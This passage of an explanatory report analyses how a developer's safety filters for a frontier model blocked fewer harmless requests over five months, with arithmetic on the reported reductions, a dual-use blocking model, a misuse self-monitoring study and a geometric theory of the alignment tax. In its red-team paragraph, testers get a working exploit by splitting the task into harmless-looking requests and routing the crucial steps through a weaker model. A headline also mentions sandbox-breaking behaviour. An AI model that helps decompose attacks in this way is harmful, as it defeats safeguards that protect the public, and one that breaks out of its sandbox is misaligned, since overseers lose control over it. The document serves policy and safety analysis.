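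Only the first of these supports the view that engineering makes safety cheaper. Harrington and colleagues consider unexpected innovation an important reason for the errors in unit cost estimates, especially for incentive-based rules. According to Legal Planet (2022), an environmental law blog, letting companies choose how to comply tends to lower costs. Most car standards allow this, as do the safety requirements AI developers set for themselves.

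Most later surveys also find that predictions were usually too high. But averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost can exaggerate this tendency. If one prediction is twice the actual cost and another is half the actual cost, the errors are symmetric, yet the average ratio is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25.

Cost estimates were too low for about a quarter of the rules that Harrington and colleagues studied. Legal Planet notes that regulations often provide relief if compliance costs much more than expected.

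### Fable's filters from June to November 2026

Anthropic changed Claude Fable's filters at least five times in the five months after launch. Some changes blocked fewer harmless requests and others blocked more.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with very broad filters | Most biology and chemistry requests go to a weaker model |
| Mid-June | A visible filter replaces hidden limits on AI development work | Anthropic warns of more false positives |
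| July 1 | A new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported | More harmless coding requests blocked |
| August 7 | A rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Version 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code, with a wider safety margin | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users |
| November 9 | Version 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than version 5.1 |

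The mid-June change made the safeguard more transparent but less precise. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

In July, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to block one reported technique. It also explained why it had given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, and with a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only requests that are probably harmless. Making the classifier more accurate on ordinary requests therefore doesn't by itself remove the need for a margin.

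The August update mostly improved the classifier's precision. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained it on new examples. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, while people asking about symptoms or lab results should see far fewer fallbacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the excessive blocking had become a running joke by then.

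#### What the 60% figure for version 5.1 means

News reports disagree about what fell by 60% in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same figure as a reduction in false positives. Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer false positives, because an intervention can be correct. ITPro also quotes Anthropic's explanation that part of the fall came from letting users search for software flaws. That part reflects a change in the requirement rather than more precise safeguards.

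Suppose Fable 5 made 100 interventions and version 5.1 avoids 60 of them, 30 because the new rules allow searches for flaws, which the old rules were meant to block, and 30 because of better precision. Better precision then avoided 30 of the 70 interventions that would still have been possible under the new rules, or 43%. The real split between rule changes and better precision is not public.

Tests on work that the filter was never meant to block give better evidence of its precision. Anthropic collected cybersecurity sessions from users of older Opus models and had another AI model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those spent fixing known flaws. Version 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

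The filter's gain in precision does not seem to have come from letting more attacks through. An automated attacker with 400 attempts per task had about as much difficulty with version 5.1 as with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on version 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the crucial steps.

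#### The November update

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early testing of version 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

The overall fall of 55% makes it possible to estimate how the blocks were divided. If cybersecurity accounted for a share c of version 5.1's blocks and biology for the rest, then

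0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55,

so c is about 75%. Biology's share of the blocks therefore rose from roughly a quarter in version 5.1 to a third in version 5.2. These shares are approximate because all three percentages are rounded.

If the two 60% figures for cybersecurity measure the same thing, the combined updates leave version 5.2 with 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% as many cybersecurity blocks as Fable 5. For biology, the figure is 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%. These estimates rely on Anthropic's figures, and changes in who uses Fable could affect them. But even reductions half as large would be strong evidence that engineers can make a broad filter much less disruptive within months.

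Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This pressure encourages a developer to block more precisely, but also to loosen the requirement. Outsiders who see only the number of blocks can't tell which the developer did.

#### Better models as better monitors

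More capable models may also be better at detecting misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for signs of misuse right after responding. This needs little extra computing, because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the assessments improve as the models improve.

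This supports the expectation that precision will keep improving, but the comparison is with another classifier's judgment, which can be wrong. Also, a false-positive rate of 1% is acceptable for choosing conversations to review but would be high for a filter that blocks answers, because it would stop 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

### The requirement grows with the model's abilities

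Anthropic ties its safeguards to what a model can do, so the requirements are meant to change as models become more capable. Before Fable, its biology filters blocked only a narrow set of requests related to weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended them to most of biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because the model could do more real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

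Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in version 5.1, which continued the pattern. Precision improved enough to outweigh the wider margin, but users would have gained more if the margin had stayed the same.

The requirement can also rise in steps. Anthropic distinguishes between a model that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon and one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It places version 5.1 in the first category. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that version 5.2 has not reached the second category, but notes that its results improved and says Anthropic should specify what result would put a model there. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If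 a later model reaches the second category, Anthropic may need broader filters again, even if its classifiers are much more accurate by then.

A developer can also relax a requirement. Anthropic did so in version 5.1 for searches of source code, because such searches mostly help defenders, while attackers more often search compiled programs. Requirements that restrict a particular skill may loosen as other models acquire it, since blocking it in Fable alone then prevents little harm.

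The trend may therefore depend on which model is measured. For a fixed level of ability, the capability cost will probably fall, because filters improve and the ability becomes more common. But the newest and strongest model may need broad filters at launch, because its developer has had little time to learn which uses are harmless.

### When refusing a virologist is not a mistake

The optimistic argument is weakest for *dual-use* research, in which the same knowledge can help or harm people. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. After the August update, Anthropic still had Fable pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional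 biology research or drug development.

A legitimate virologist and an attacker may ask exactly the same question, and no classifier can distinguish them from the text alone. Let p be the share of people asking the question who are malicious, H the harm if one of them gets an answer, and B the benefit of answering someone legitimate. A developer that weighs harm and benefit equally should block the question if

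p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 is malicious, that answering a malicious person does harm H of 1,000,000, and that answering a legitimate person brings benefit B of 10. The expected harm of an answer is 100 and the expected benefit is just under 10, so the developer should block the question. Of every 10,000 people the filter blocks, 9,999 are legitimate, even though the classifier has made no mistake. These people lose useful help, and that capability cost comes from the requirement rather than from imprecision in the classifier.

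More information about the user can change the result. If checks on identity and employment reduce p to one in a million, the expected harm falls to 1 and the developer should answer. Verified access can therefore restore capability that a better classifier can't, though only for people who pass the checks.

How much of the capability cost comes from imprecision depends on whether one counts blocked requests or weighs them by importance. Most of the biology requests that Fable diverted at launch evidently did not need to be diverted, since Anthropic removed about 91% of the fallbacks over the next two updates and reports that the filters remained effective. But the remaining blocks fall mainly on professional research, where a stronger model may be worth much more than it is for a question about a lab result. Version 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Pogorelec. The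 updates have therefore given people who want health information almost all the benefit that better precision can offer, but have done little for virologists without verified access.

### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

A similar distinction between removable and permanent capability costs may apply to safety training, which changes the model itself. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of this cost, known as the alignment tax. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Safety training moves the model's representations in the safety direction, and the tax depends on how much of that movement also changes the model's capabilities.

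For a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, Young defines the *tax rate* as

tax rate = (cos α)².

At 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and the tax rate is 0.25. With several capabilities, the calculation uses the space their directions span, called the *capability subspace*. The safety direction's projection onto this space is like a stick's shadow on the ground, and the tax rate is the square of the projection's length.

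Developers can avoid the tax by moving only in directions that leave the capabilities unchanged, but this gives up some safety. If training can move the representations by a total distance B, the most safety it can gain without affecting any capability is

B × √(1 − tax rate).

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain possible with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% of B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% |
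| 45° | 0.50 | 71% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0° | 1 | 0% |

The name "tax rate" is somewhat misleading. The rate measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but squaring removes the sign that would show whether improving one harms the other. When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, moving toward safety also improves the capability. At 120 degrees, it reduces the capability by the same amount, yet the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Young writes that at a rate of 1 any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's equations this is true only if the two directions are opposite.

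#### Which part shrinks as models grow

Young divides the tax rate into a permanent part, τ₀, and a part that depends on the model's size. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so even unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If m capabilities overlap with safety only for this reason, and their directions are random, the tax rate is approximately

τ₀ + m ÷ d.

Suppose τ₀ is 0.25, m is 40 and d is 4,000. The tax rate is 0.26, and doubling the number of dimensions lowers it only to 0.255. If developers also want to preserve twice as many capabilities in the larger model, the rate stays at 0.26. Larger models therefore have a lower tax rate only if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of capabilities developers want to preserve.

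The permanent part of the tax comes from skills inherently connected to safety. Young expects chemistry to be one of these, because making useful compounds requires the same knowledge as making dangerous ones. Persuasive writing may be another, since persuading and manipulating people both depend on understanding what they believe. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink toward zero as models grow.

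#### Whether anyone has tested it

Young's paper contains proofs and predictions but no experiments. Young shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, including the success of averaging a model's weights from before and after training, but does not count them as evidence because many similar theories would fit them too.

The theory also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, at least for small changes to the model, and its formula for larger models assumes that unrelated concepts are arranged at random. Young notes that real models learn more structured arrangements. The analysis describes average performance, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for unusual prompts, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against them.

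A laboratory could test the theory by training a series of models that differ only in size. Researchers would measure the angle between safety and each skill before safety training. Afterward, they would check whether the skills predicted to lose the most had done so, and whether the loss in arithmetic shrank as models grew while the loss in chemistry leveled off. Until someone runs this test, the theory gives a reason to expect a permanent loss in fields like chemistry, but no estimate of how large it would be.
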